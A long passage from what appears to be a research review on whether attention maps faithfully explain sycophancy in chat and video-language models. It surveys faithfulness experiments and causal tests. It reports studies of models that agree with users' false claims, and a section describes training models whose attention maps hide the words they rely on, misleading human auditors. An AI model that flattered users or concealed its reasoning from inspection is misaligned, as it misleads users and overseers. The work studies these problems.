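Attention heads read the residual streams from earlier layers, and the stream at each position may hold much more than the original token. Suppose a user asks what the table in a video is made of. In an early layer, a head at the word "table" can copy "glass" from the video. A later head at the final position can then get the answer from "table" and give the video almost no weight. The later head's attention map would show attention to the user's text, even though the answer came from the video.

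*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) estimated how much BERT's vectors mix information from different tokens by measuring how strongly each vector responds to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, a token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of the response at its position. After the twelfth and last layer, it accounted for 10.7%, and at 30% of positions some other token had a larger share. The original token could still be recovered from 93% of the final vectors, so a position usually keeps its identity while taking on content from other tokens. In models that attend only backwards, a position can take on content only from earlier positions. If the video comes before the user's words, the vectors for those words can therefore take on content from the video, but not the reverse.

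A token can also use information it copied in an earlier layer without attending to the source again. If the final token copies "glass" from the video in layer 12, its residual stream still holds the information in layer 27 unless an intervening layer removes it. The weights in layer 27 reflect only what the heads attend to in that layer. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) pointed out that tracing information by attention weights alone ignores what the residual stream carries forward.

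MLPs also write to the residual stream, but they have no attention weights. If an MLP retrieves "nitrogen" at the word "atmosphere" and a head carries it to the final position, the map shows attention to "atmosphere", just as it would if the head had copied only the word's ordinary meaning. MLPs can also amplify a weak signal from the evidence or erase a strong one, and the map would look the same either way.

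### Cancelling heads and interchangeable weights

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and these can oppose each other. If two heads each give the evidence a weight of 0.6, but one raises the correct answer's logit by 1.2 and the other lowers it by 1.2, the average map shows strong attention to the evidence even though the net direct effect is zero. The averages in the image and video studies of sycophancy can't reveal this opposition. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure can, because it compares each head's contribution with the layer's combined output and gives opposing contributions opposite signs.

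Even within one head, different weights can produce exactly the same output. For example, suppose a head has one-dimensional value vectors and attends to three tokens with values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) give an output of 2, and so do the weights (0.10, 0.80, 0.10). If the middle token is the evidence, it can receive 10% or 80% of the attention without affecting the rest of the model.

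Brunner and colleagues proved that this is possible in general. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors of $n$ tokens. Its rank cannot exceed the head's dimension $d_v$. When $n>d_v+1$, there are non-zero changes to a row of weights, $\delta$, that satisfy

$$\delta T=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_j\delta_j=0.$$

The first condition leaves the head's output unchanged, and the second keeps the sum of the weights at 1. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough $\delta$ makes none of them negative. Infinitely many sets of weights therefore give the same output. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so this is true for any input of more than 65 tokens.

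The theorem shows that nobody can recover the weights from the output, but most changes to the weights still alter the output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds that the proof leaves out how a model generates its weights. A model computes them from queries and keys, and the size of the key vectors limits which alternative weights a head could produce.

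Brunner and colleagues propose *effective attention* as a remedy, which subtracts the part of the weights that cannot affect the output. In BERT, this removed the large attention peak on the separator token in the middle layers. But the remaining values can be negative and may not sum to 1, so they are no longer shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose values are again shares of attention.

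### Norms, rollout and gradients

Weighting attention by vector length, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, discounts most sinks. When they used it to match German words with their English translations inside a translation model, the error rate in the best layer fell from 29.8% to 25.0%. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked tokens by several measures, set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked ones to zero throughout the model, and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. They left sinks intact, because removing them damages a model out of proportion to their meaning. Raw attention was the worst measure for identifying which tokens mattered. Taking length into account improved it, and taking direction into account improved it more. However, the direction they used was that of the layer's whole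 output, which may have little to do with the difference between the right answer and the user's.

Abnar and Zuidema tackled copying across layers. Their *attention rollout* averages each layer's attention matrix $W$ over heads and mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the information that stays in place. It then multiplies the layers together:

$$A_l=\tfrac12 W_l+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1.$$

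Suppose that in layer 1 the word "table" gives 80% of its attention to the video and the rest to itself, while the final token attends only to itself. In layer 2 the final token gives 60% to "table" and 40% to itself. A raw map shows no attention from the final token to the video in either layer. Rollout halves the 80% and 60% weights to 40% and 30% and multiplies them, which gives the video a weight of 12%. *Attention flow*, the other method, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output.

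In a small six-layer model that predicted whether a verb should be singular or plural, Abnar and Zuidema compared these scores with the effect of blanking out each word. At the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But in a compact version of BERT trained to classify sentiment, where they compared the scores with input gradients instead, all three correlations were below 0.15. They also warned that in models where tokens cannot attend to later ones, rollout and flow would favour early tokens unless researchers corrected for it.

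Later results with such models support the caution. *AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on a generative model that reads images and text, and rollout produced large artefacts at the last two image patches. On a question-answering set, rollout's average precision in locating the relevant text was 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for a method that perturbs attention and measures the effect on the output. Flow required too much computation to run on large models. Its computing time grows with the fourth power of the input length, so doubling the prompt multiplies the time by 16.

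Rollout has a deeper limitation for studying sycophancy. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout scores do not depend on which answer has the highest logit. Rollout would therefore give the same score to a token that supports "glass" and one that supports "wood". It also ignores value vectors and MLPs, and treats 90% of attention on a sink as 90% of the information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) accordingly uses the word "influence" only for propagation within the rollout calculation, not for what happens to the model's actual vectors.

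Gradients bring the answer back in. If $y$ is the logit gap between two answers, its gradient with respect to an attention weight estimates how much the gap would change if that weight rose slightly. Multiplying by the weight itself gives

$$a_{ij}\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}}=a_{ij}\,\tilde v_j\cdot\nabla_{\!o}\,y,$$

where $\nabla_{\!o}\,y$ is the direction in which a change to the head's output would increase $y$ fastest. This is the token's contribution measured along the direction that matters for the answer, including the effect of later layers. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared it with plain attention in text classifiers that used two kinds of attention. Removing the top-ranked token changed 11.7% and 8.2% of decisions with gradient weighting, against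 8.4% and 5.4% without it.

A gradient describes only small changes, though, and replacing all the evidence for an answer with a user's claim is a large one. If $y$ is a probability and the model gives "glass" a probability of 99.9%, the gradient is close to zero even if removing the video would change the answer completely. Using logits avoids this problem, but a gradient can still miss the effect of an MLP whose output changes abruptly once a signal crosses some threshold.

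### Applying this to low attention to the evidence

Suppose now that the user claims the glass table in the video is wooden, and a map shows how much attention the final token gives to the video. Each gap between weight and influence can mislead in both directions, although some matter more in one:

| Source of the gap | Low weight, strong influence | High weight, little or no influence |
|---|---|---|
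| Length and direction of value vectors | A long vector points straight at "glass" | The weight falls on sinks, or on details unrelated to the material |
| Earlier copying | The final token reads "glass" from the word "table" | The head copies what the final token already has |
| Residual stream | The final token copied "glass" many layers ago | A later layer removes what this head adds |
| MLPs | An MLP amplifies a faint signal | An MLP erases a strong one |
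| Several heads | One head reads the table and the average hides it | Heads for and against "glass" cancel out |
| Interchangeable weights | Other tokens supply the same vector in combination | A lower weight would have given the same output |

These objections apply most strongly to the level of attention, and a change in attention between two prompts is better evidence. If the video comes before the user's message and the model attends only backwards, the video's value vectors are identical in both prompts. A head that halves its weight on one video token therefore copies half as much from it, whatever the length or direction of the vector. The objection about vector length then applies only because studies add up attention across many tokens and heads.

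That addition can hide whether a shift in attention matters to the answer. When Zhang and colleagues removed image sinks from four models, 10 to 21 percentage points of the question's attention moved to a text sink, but the models still gave the same answer to 94% to 99% of questions. REVEAL's average fall was about 5 points, which is clearly compatible with unchanged answers. Sinks may not explain that fall, since the one model in Zhang and colleagues' study built on the Qwen2.5 language model had hardly any, and REVEAL's newer model belongs to the same family. The fall may also have come too late in the network to affect the answer. It was largest in the last layer, by which time the final token may have finished copying from the video. *SAGE* (2026) found that attention in the early and late layers tends to go to the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle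 layers changes with the prompt.

Where the lost attention goes matters as much as where it came from. If a head moves a share $\varepsilon$ of its weight from a video token to a token in the user's claim, its output changes by

$$\varepsilon\,(\tilde v_{\text{claim}}-\tilde v_{\text{video}}).$$

If the claim's token has already picked up "glass" from the video, the two tokens' vectors may be similar, and shifting attention from the video to the claim may do little. If the claim's token carries "wood", the shift both reduces the head's support for the right answer and increases its support for the wrong one. If the video token was a sink, nearly all of the effect comes from the claim. The model would then have given in because of the content of the user's message, even though the map showed attention moving away from the video.

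## Experiments on whether attention explains predictions

Theory shows that a token's attention weight in a transformer can differ from its influence on the output, but not how often this happens in trained models. Researchers began measuring this in 2019 because many papers on language models presented attention heatmaps as explanations of predictions. Most early experiments used small text classifiers.

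### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mainly with a recurrent network called a BiLSTM. It reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called a hidden state. Each hidden state can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a final layer turns that average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace trained these models on seven two-way classification tasks, with texts including film reviews, tweets, news and hospital discharge notes. They also covered question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

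"Attention is not Explanation" tested whether the words with the most attention also matter most by two other measures. One was the gradient of the output with respect to each word, and the other was leave-one-out importance, the change in the output when a word is deleted. The paper compared rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With a BiLSTM encoder, the average $\tau$ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. On IMDb film reviews it was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs, where unrelated rankings would agree on half. Leave-one-out importance matched attention no better (0.05 to 0.44). With an encoder that processes each word separately, however, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

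Jain and Wallace then edited the trained models' attention weights without changing the hidden states. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times, and the prediction often barely moved, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 in question answering). For many texts, they found weights almost as far from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the adversarial weights on "was", yet the output stayed at 0.01, strongly negative. They argued that the two words can't both be responsible, so a heatmap that highlights "waste" is misleading. Discharge notes that indicated diabetes were an exception. Changing their weights did change the prediction, probably because it depends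 on a few telltale words in such cases.

They acknowledged that the many irrelevant words in a text might add noise to $\tau$. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided this problem by counting how many words a reader would have to check, in order of attention, to find the single most influential one. Ordinary attention still did poorly on one of their tasks, but it became more faithful when they trained it on words that people had marked as reasons.

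### Removing the most-attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the hidden states that matter to the rest of the model, regardless of which words those states came from. Their classifiers sorted reviews and online questions into five or ten classes. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and ran the final layer again.

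Serrano and Smith found that removing the most-attended item usually changed a model's output more than removing a random one. But in recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of texts. They therefore kept removing items in order of attention until the class changed, and compared this with removing them in order of the gradient with respect to each attention weight. The attention order needed fewer removals than a random order. But in every model whose encoder mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Some models kept their original prediction until most of the attended items were removed.

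The encoder made a large difference here too. With no encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. With an encoder that mixed only neighbouring words, the class changed sooner than with a recurrent one. The recurrent network apparently spreads the decisive information over many hidden states, so removing the one at "waste" leaves information from that word in the others.

### One explanation or the only explanation

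Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from shuffled and adversarial weights. The components that compute a model's attention weights are trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those components and searched for new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that take the whole model into account and ran them on the same kind of recurrent classifier.

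"Attention is not not Explanation" first tests a baseline that gives every word the same weight. On two news tasks this hardly changed the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, which fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. Shuffling the weights on such tasks can't show whether attention explains predictions, because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". On the diabetes notes the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the learned attention weights helped somewhat.

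Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary from that alone. The weights stayed similar for short film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) but varied widely for notes on patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial weights for those notes less impressive.

They also used attention weights from the recurrent model to guide a simpler one that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be no help. F1 scores for the simpler model were:

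| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their fourth test, in which they trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending differently. For an adversary $a$ and an original $b$, training minimised

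$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b),$$

where TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL measures how far their attention weights differ, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards the difference. On all four tasks, they found adversaries with clearly different attention and about the same F1 score as the original. So such models do exist, although for a given loss of accuracy their attention differed less than the separate searches for each text had suggested.

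The simpler model mostly did poorly with the adversaries' weights, and Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that ordinary attention captures something meaningful that an adversary loses. They are right about the words, but the result is weaker evidence about faithfulness. The adversary that supplied the weights for the last row scored 0.905 on IMDb by itself, but the simpler model scored only 0.700 with those weights. The adversary had probably moved information from the informative words to the hidden states it attended to. If so, its weights may have correctly shown which hidden states it used, even though they were useless to a model that can't move information.

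The best-known objection in "Attention is not not Explanation" is that "existence does not entail exclusivity". A binary classifier reduces a review of perhaps 179 words to one number, and many different weightings can give the same number. Finding another weighting doesn't show that the model's actual one is a false explanation, because it may be one of several. This is a good reply to anyone who infers that the original weights played no part. It doesn't support the stronger claim that the prediction would have been different if the model had attended elsewhere, which is the kind of claim people make when they attribute sycophancy to attention.

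Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, showed why the weights were so interchangeable. In these classifiers the final logit is a weighted average of the logits that the hidden states would each produce alone:

$$\text{logit}=\sum_t \alpha_t\,\hat p_t.$$

If every word's hidden state gives the same prediction, changing the attention weights can't change the answer. Real models came close to this. On one news task, a single word's hidden state gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, and shuffling the weights lowered F1 by only 3.9 points. When Tutek and Šnajder trained the hidden states to stay close to the words they came from, the average probability fell to 0.615 and shuffling lowered F1 by 14.6 points. The model's score without shuffling dropped by less than a point. In preliminary tests with ordinary recurrent networks, attention mattered less as layers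 were added. On IMDb, shuffling lowered the score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor sees only the weights that a model actually produces, so adversarial weights that no model produces would not fool anyone. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models whose real weights are misleading. They picked words that a task depends on and added a penalty to the training objective,

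$$-\lambda\log(1-m),$$

where $m$ is the total attention on those words. The penalty grows as $m$ rises, so training pushes attention away from the words, but nothing stops the model from using them.

One of the models was BERT, which has 12 attention heads in each layer. It had to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia. Its accuracy was 50.4% without the review, about the same as guessing, and 90.8% with it. Training with a penalty on the head that attended to the review most reduced that head's attention to the review from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 90.2%.

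In simpler models, Pruthi and colleagues found two ways of doing this. A recurrent model that identified gender from pronouns first passed the information to neighbouring words. It was still right more than 99% of the time after they set the attention on the pronouns to zero. A model that couldn't pass information between words made the pronouns' vectors longer, which compensated for their small attention weights. When they set those weights to zero, its accuracy fell to about 50%.

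The researchers then showed attention heatmaps to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced a model's guess that someone was a physician or a surgeon. The students said yes for 66% of the predictions from the model with ordinary attention. They said yes for none of the predictions from the model with manipulated attention, although it also relied on gender. They rated its heatmaps 2.67 out of 4 for capturing what drove the predictions, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary ones.

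### Plausible and faithful explanations

The students judged the heatmaps by whether they looked like sensible reasons. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, and distinguish it from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They argue that human judgement can't measure faithfulness, since someone who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people work better without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how it reached its answers.

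Attention maps of sycophancy are highly plausible as explanations, because a person who looks away from the evidence to watch the other speaker's face may well be about to give in. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against using correct answers to judge faithfulness, since an explanation should account for both right and wrong outputs. Suppose a model changes its answer after a user objects, with much of its attention on the objection. The map looks like evidence of sycophancy if the new answer is wrong, but like evidence that the model listened if it is right.

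"Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems" traces the tests in this debate to three assumptions. Arguments from adversarial models assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Searching for other attention weights that leave a single prediction unchanged assumes that similar decisions on similar inputs come from similar reasoning. Tests that remove words assume that each word contributes independently. All three assumptions are doubtful for sycophancy. Two models might give the same answers even though one gave in because the objection disrupted its use of the evidence and the other because training rewarded agreement. Removing "don't" from "I don't think that's right" turns an objection into support, so the word's effect can't be measured separately from the rest of the sentence.

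A single counterexample can refute the claim that an explanation method is always faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to have one. They would rather measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. For sycophancy, attention might explain why a model reverses its answers about videos but not why it reverses its answers about exam questions.

### Saliency methods instead of attention

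Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, question why anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered would use attention at all. Saliency methods, which score each input token by its effect on a chosen output, already exist for that purpose. For an output $y$ and an input vector $x_i$, two common scores are

$$\nabla_{x_i}y\cdot x_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad y(x)-y(x\text{ with }x_i=0).$$

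One score is the gradient multiplied by the input. The other, called occlusion, is the change in the output when the researcher blanks out the token. Both scores cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one step in the middle. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

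Saliency methods that blank out a token can create an input unlike anything in training, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the token was important. A list of token scores also can't show how tokens combine. In the dispute over sycophancy, if $y$ is the logit of the user's answer minus that of the original answer, saliency can estimate how much the video and the objection each contributed to the reversal. But it can't show whether the objection worked by drawing attention away from the video, because it adds up all the routes from a token to the output. Bastings and Filippova themselves regard the role of attention inside a model as a legitimate research subject, separate from the question of which inputs mattered.

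Grimsley and colleagues argue that attention cannot be a causal explanation because nobody can change it while keeping every other variable fixed. But an intervention only needs to keep fixed what the model computed before the attention weights, and a researcher can do this by overwriting the weights, as Jain and Wallace did. Any later changes are effects of the intervention, not confounders. A more practical worry is that the edited weights may put the model in a state it would never reach by itself.

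### Where the debate stands

Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) surveyed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* According to Lopardo and colleagues, the survey's answer depends on the task, with better results for syntax, such as identifying parts of speech. Lopardo and colleagues add that neither side has a conclusive theoretical argument. They favour gradient and perturbation methods, which captured more than attention did in the small model they analysed mathematically. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) urges extreme care but sees a use for attention in diagnosing models that focus on the wrong part of the data, which is how studies of sycophancy use it.

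Confidence in the correlation tests has also weakened. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites work by Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among many explanation methods. If gradients and other scores also disagree with each other, a low correlation with attention doesn't show which of them is wrong. Tests that change something and observe the output don't have this problem.

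In most recent tests of this kind on transformers, attention was a poor guide to what drives predictions. Raw attention came last in the token-removal experiment by Cunningham and Muça Cirone. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) compared attention with activation patching, which copies internal activations between runs, in a transformer trained on number theory. The position with the largest causal effect, the prime 31, got almost no attention. The prime 11 was among the two most-attended positions but not among the ten with the largest effects. Attention correctly suggested that the model relied mainly on primes, but it was misleading about which ones.

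*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) comes closest to sycophancy, because it compares two outcomes of the same kind of instruction. The study told a language model not to use a certain word and measured attention just before the model obeyed or failed. On the prompts that most strongly encouraged the forbidden word, "Do not" received an average weight of 0.006 in both cases, while the word itself received 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. Average attention therefore doesn't explain why the outcomes differed, though the averages cover all heads, and a few decisive heads could still have differed. Someone who saw a map of only the failures might have blamed them on the forbidden word receiving about twice as much attention as "Do not", but the same was true when the model obeyed.

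In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the question as contested and noted that most of the evidence came from encoder models used for classification.

### What carries over to chat models

The finding that shuffled weights barely matter does not apply to a chat model as a whole. A recurrent network moves information between words before attention begins, so it can do without attention on an easy task. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information between words, so shuffling every head would cut the answer off from the question. Even in models with a recurrent encoder, attention mattered more for translation than for easy tasks. When Pruthi and colleagues gave all source words equal weight in one such translation model, its BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, fell from 24.4 to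 18.5.

Changing the attention in a single head or layer may not change the prediction, because other heads can carry the same information and earlier layers may already have delivered it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 review, describes early experiments in which researchers removed heads and found that those with the highest average attention were not necessarily the most important. Sycophancy studies that pick out a few heads or layers therefore face the problem that Jain and Wallace found, even if it does not apply to a model's attention as a whole.

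The mixing of information between hidden states does carry over, and dozens of layers provide many more opportunities for it. Attention to the user's objection may therefore partly be attention to information from the video that has mixed into the hidden states of the objection's words.

When a model outputs a single number, many different attention patterns can produce the same output. This is only partly true of chat models, because they choose among many thousands of tokens, which leaves less room for different patterns to give the same result. But a study of reversals often reduces the output to the logit gap between two answers, and many attention patterns can give the same gap at one token. Fewer of those patterns would also reproduce the apology and reasoning that follow.

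The BERT experiment by Pruthi and colleagues is direct evidence that a model with many layers and heads can be trained to use words without its attention maps showing it. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary chat models do this, since nobody normally penalises them for attending to particular words. But a developer who tried to fix sycophancy by training a model to keep its attention on the evidence would be using a similar method, and the model could keep giving in to users even if its attention maps improved.

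### The same tests applied to a reversal

Each of these experiments has a counterpart for a claim that lost attention made a model give in:

| Original test | Question about sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Correlation with deletion or gradients | Are the tokens that gain attention under pressure the ones whose deletion would prevent the reversal? |
| Removal in order of attention | How much of the most-attended evidence must a researcher remove, without any pressure, before the answer changes? |
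| Shuffled or adversarial weights | Would other attention patterns produce the same reversal? |
| Equal weights | Does the model still give in when the suspected heads spread their attention evenly? |
| Different random seeds | Is the shift under pressure larger than the shift between harmless rewordings of the prompt? |
| Weights as a guide for a simpler model | Does a simple classifier read the video better with the unpressured weights than with the pressured ones? |
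| Adversaries trained as whole models | Can a model learn to keep its attention on the evidence and give in just as often? |
| Training to hide reliance | Can a model learn to give the user's words almost no weight and still follow them? |

Some other attention pattern will nearly always produce the same reversal, but we learn little from a pattern that no conversation would cause. A more informative experiment restores the attention pattern that the persuaded model had before the user pressured it. If the model still gives in, the change in attention made no difference to that reversal. If it keeps its original answer, the change was necessary for the reversal in that conversation, even if many other patterns would also have led to the wrong answer.

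If a model gave in to a user while still attending to the evidence, that would show that sycophancy doesn't require attention to shift away from the evidence. It would not show how an ordinary model gives in, since two models can reach the same wrong answer in different ways.

Rewording the question is the easiest of these tests to run. Most researchers can't afford to retrain a chat model with eight random seeds, but they can ask the same neutral question about a video in twenty ways and record how much the attention varies. The fall of about 5 percentage points in REVEAL's instruction-tuned models is weak evidence of an effect specific to pressure if neutral rewordings move attention by 4 points, but it at least needs an explanation if they move it by only half a point.

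## Changing the evidence or the user's words

The simplest causal test of the attention explanation leaves attention alone. A researcher changes one part of the input, such as the video or the user's message, keeps everything else the same and runs the model again. If $Y(v,u)$ is the average outcome with video $v$ and message $u$, then

$$Y(v,u_{\text{pressure}})-Y(v,u_{\text{neutral}})$$

is the *total effect* of the pressure. It covers every route from the user's words to the answer, and dividing it among those routes takes interventions inside the model. A small total effect may also hide two strong routes that cancel out.

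### Replacing the video

Sethuraman and colleagues ran such a test in their recipe-prompt experiment on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which used random noise as well as real and black videos. The neutral question was "What is happening in this video?" The leading one asked for the last action and offered four steps of making an omelette as options, in their usual order. For each combination they recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. They compared the probabilities $P$ for the real video with the probabilities $Q$ for its replacement using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

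$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

| Question | Real against black video | Real against noise |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4.27 | 1.98 |
| Leading | 0.48 | 0.10 |

With the leading question, the video barely affected how the reply began, and the full replies to the real and black videos were the same. Sethuraman and colleagues understate this finding by listing it among their correlational evidence, since they changed the video themselves and observed the result.

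The experiment doesn't show that reduced attention was the reason, because a video can contribute just as much to the logits and still change the answer probabilities less. Suppose the video adds 2 to the logit gap between two answers. If the gap was 0 without the video, the favoured answer rises from 50% to 88%, and the divergence is 0.33. If the wording of the question has already pushed the gap to 5, the same 2 points raise the favoured answer only from 99.3% to 99.9%, and the divergence is 0.004.

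Changes in attention also did not match changes in influence when the researchers used prompts of intermediate strength. A weak suggestion lowered attention to the video at the first output token by only about an eighth, but halved the divergence between real and black video, to 2.06. A stronger suggestion lowered attention a little further, but the divergence rose slightly, to 2.24.

If the real video also ended with someone serving the omelette, a model that watched closely and one that guessed from the recipe would give the same answer to the leading question. A video with a different last step would have distinguished them. The neutral question was also open-ended, so its replies could begin in many more ways. The test comes from REVEAL's study of language shortcuts, in which the user expresses no opinion. It shows that text can nearly eliminate a video's effect on one model, but not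 that a user's disagreement does so.

### Agreement with false claims

REVEAL's sycophancy test does include a user with an opinion, and the model must answer the user's false claim with AGREE or DISAGREE. These are the shares of false claims that each model rejected:

| Model | False claims rejected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-nano | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 38.6% |
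| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base | 37.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | 29.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, base | 32.4% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, instruction-tuned | 25.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 25.5% |

People rejected 89.6% of a sample of 400. Ten of the eleven models did worse than guessing. Poor vision alone can't explain that, so these models must be biased towards agreement, though the bias may be towards the user or simply towards the word AGREE.

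The test lacks a control with true claims. Suppose a model rejects 30% of false claims and accepts the other 70%. If it also accepts 70% of true claims, it agrees equally often whatever the video shows. If it accepts 95% of true claims, it uses the video but needs strong evidence before it disagrees. To separate the effect of the user's endorsement from a preference for the word "yes", researchers would also have to present the same claims without a user who endorses them, and replace "yes" and "no" with other labels. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) replaced them with letters in questions where users sought confirmation of a choice. Much of older models' extra agreement with users who added "right?" then disappeared, so part of it was a tendency to answer "yes".

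Researchers can't assume that every model has this tendency, though. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that phrasing questions as yes/no changed models' answers in three languages, and according to Parikh the bias was towards "no".

Testing the models on true claims would also help explain the difference between base and instruction-tuned models. The base models rejected false claims at a rate 7 to 9 percentage points higher, and Sethuraman and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes models defer more to users. But the base models' scores are also closer to 50%, which could be because they answer more erratically. If so, they should also accept fewer true claims.

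### Questions, assertions and tags

Text experiments can vary the user's words more finely. For *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute started with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten assertions. These varied in certainty (a plain statement, a belief or a conviction), in whether "I" or "the user" held the view, and in whether the view was for or against. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to each of the 440 questions and assertions ten times. Two grader models then scored the replies from 0 to 15 for excessive agreement, flattery and three similar faults.

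Sycophancy was close to zero for questions and 24 percentage points higher for assertions. Statements phrased as convictions drew more sycophancy than those phrased as beliefs, which drew more than plain statements. "I believe" also drew more than "the user believes". Having a model rewrite an assertion as a question before answering it reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

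The questions have no correct answers, so these results can't show a model giving up a right answer for a wrong one. The scoring may also exaggerate the contrast, because a grader can hardly find excessive agreement with a user who hasn't taken a side.

Parikh found that models can also agree less when a user sounds more certain. He asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and tested both options in each case so that a model's own preference would cancel out. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" drew 27.3 percentage points more agreement than the same sentence ending in "right?", and 103 models showed the difference. Part of the difference arises because "maybe" weakens the claim, and a model can accept that either name might be better. But the difference was still 20.6 points for "I should go with Luna", where that reading is less natural. Yet telling the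 model "I've settled on Luna" before asking the neutral question raised agreement by 24 points on average, so pressure is not a single quantity that a researcher can raise or lower.

The choice of neutral message matters as much. Parikh measured the effect of "right?" against three neutral questions, each with a matching assertion:

| Neutral question | Agreement with it | Effect of "right?" |
|---|---|---|
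| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | −7.1 points |
| The same question, with both names listed | 31% | −1.4 points |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | −17.0 points |

Guo and Cui (2026) found in *BeliefScope* that the choice of neutral message can reverse the sign of the measured effect. They measured how far pressure from someone such as a manager or customer moved Qwen3-8B's judgments, on a scale from −1 to 1. Compared with an inert message, pressure moved the judgments 0.08 towards the favoured conclusion. Compared with a message that encouraged the model to weigh the evidence, the same pressure appeared to move them 0.13 away from it. REVEAL's attention curves also depend on subtracting a neutral-prompt baseline, so they have the same problem.

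### Adding evidence to the prompt

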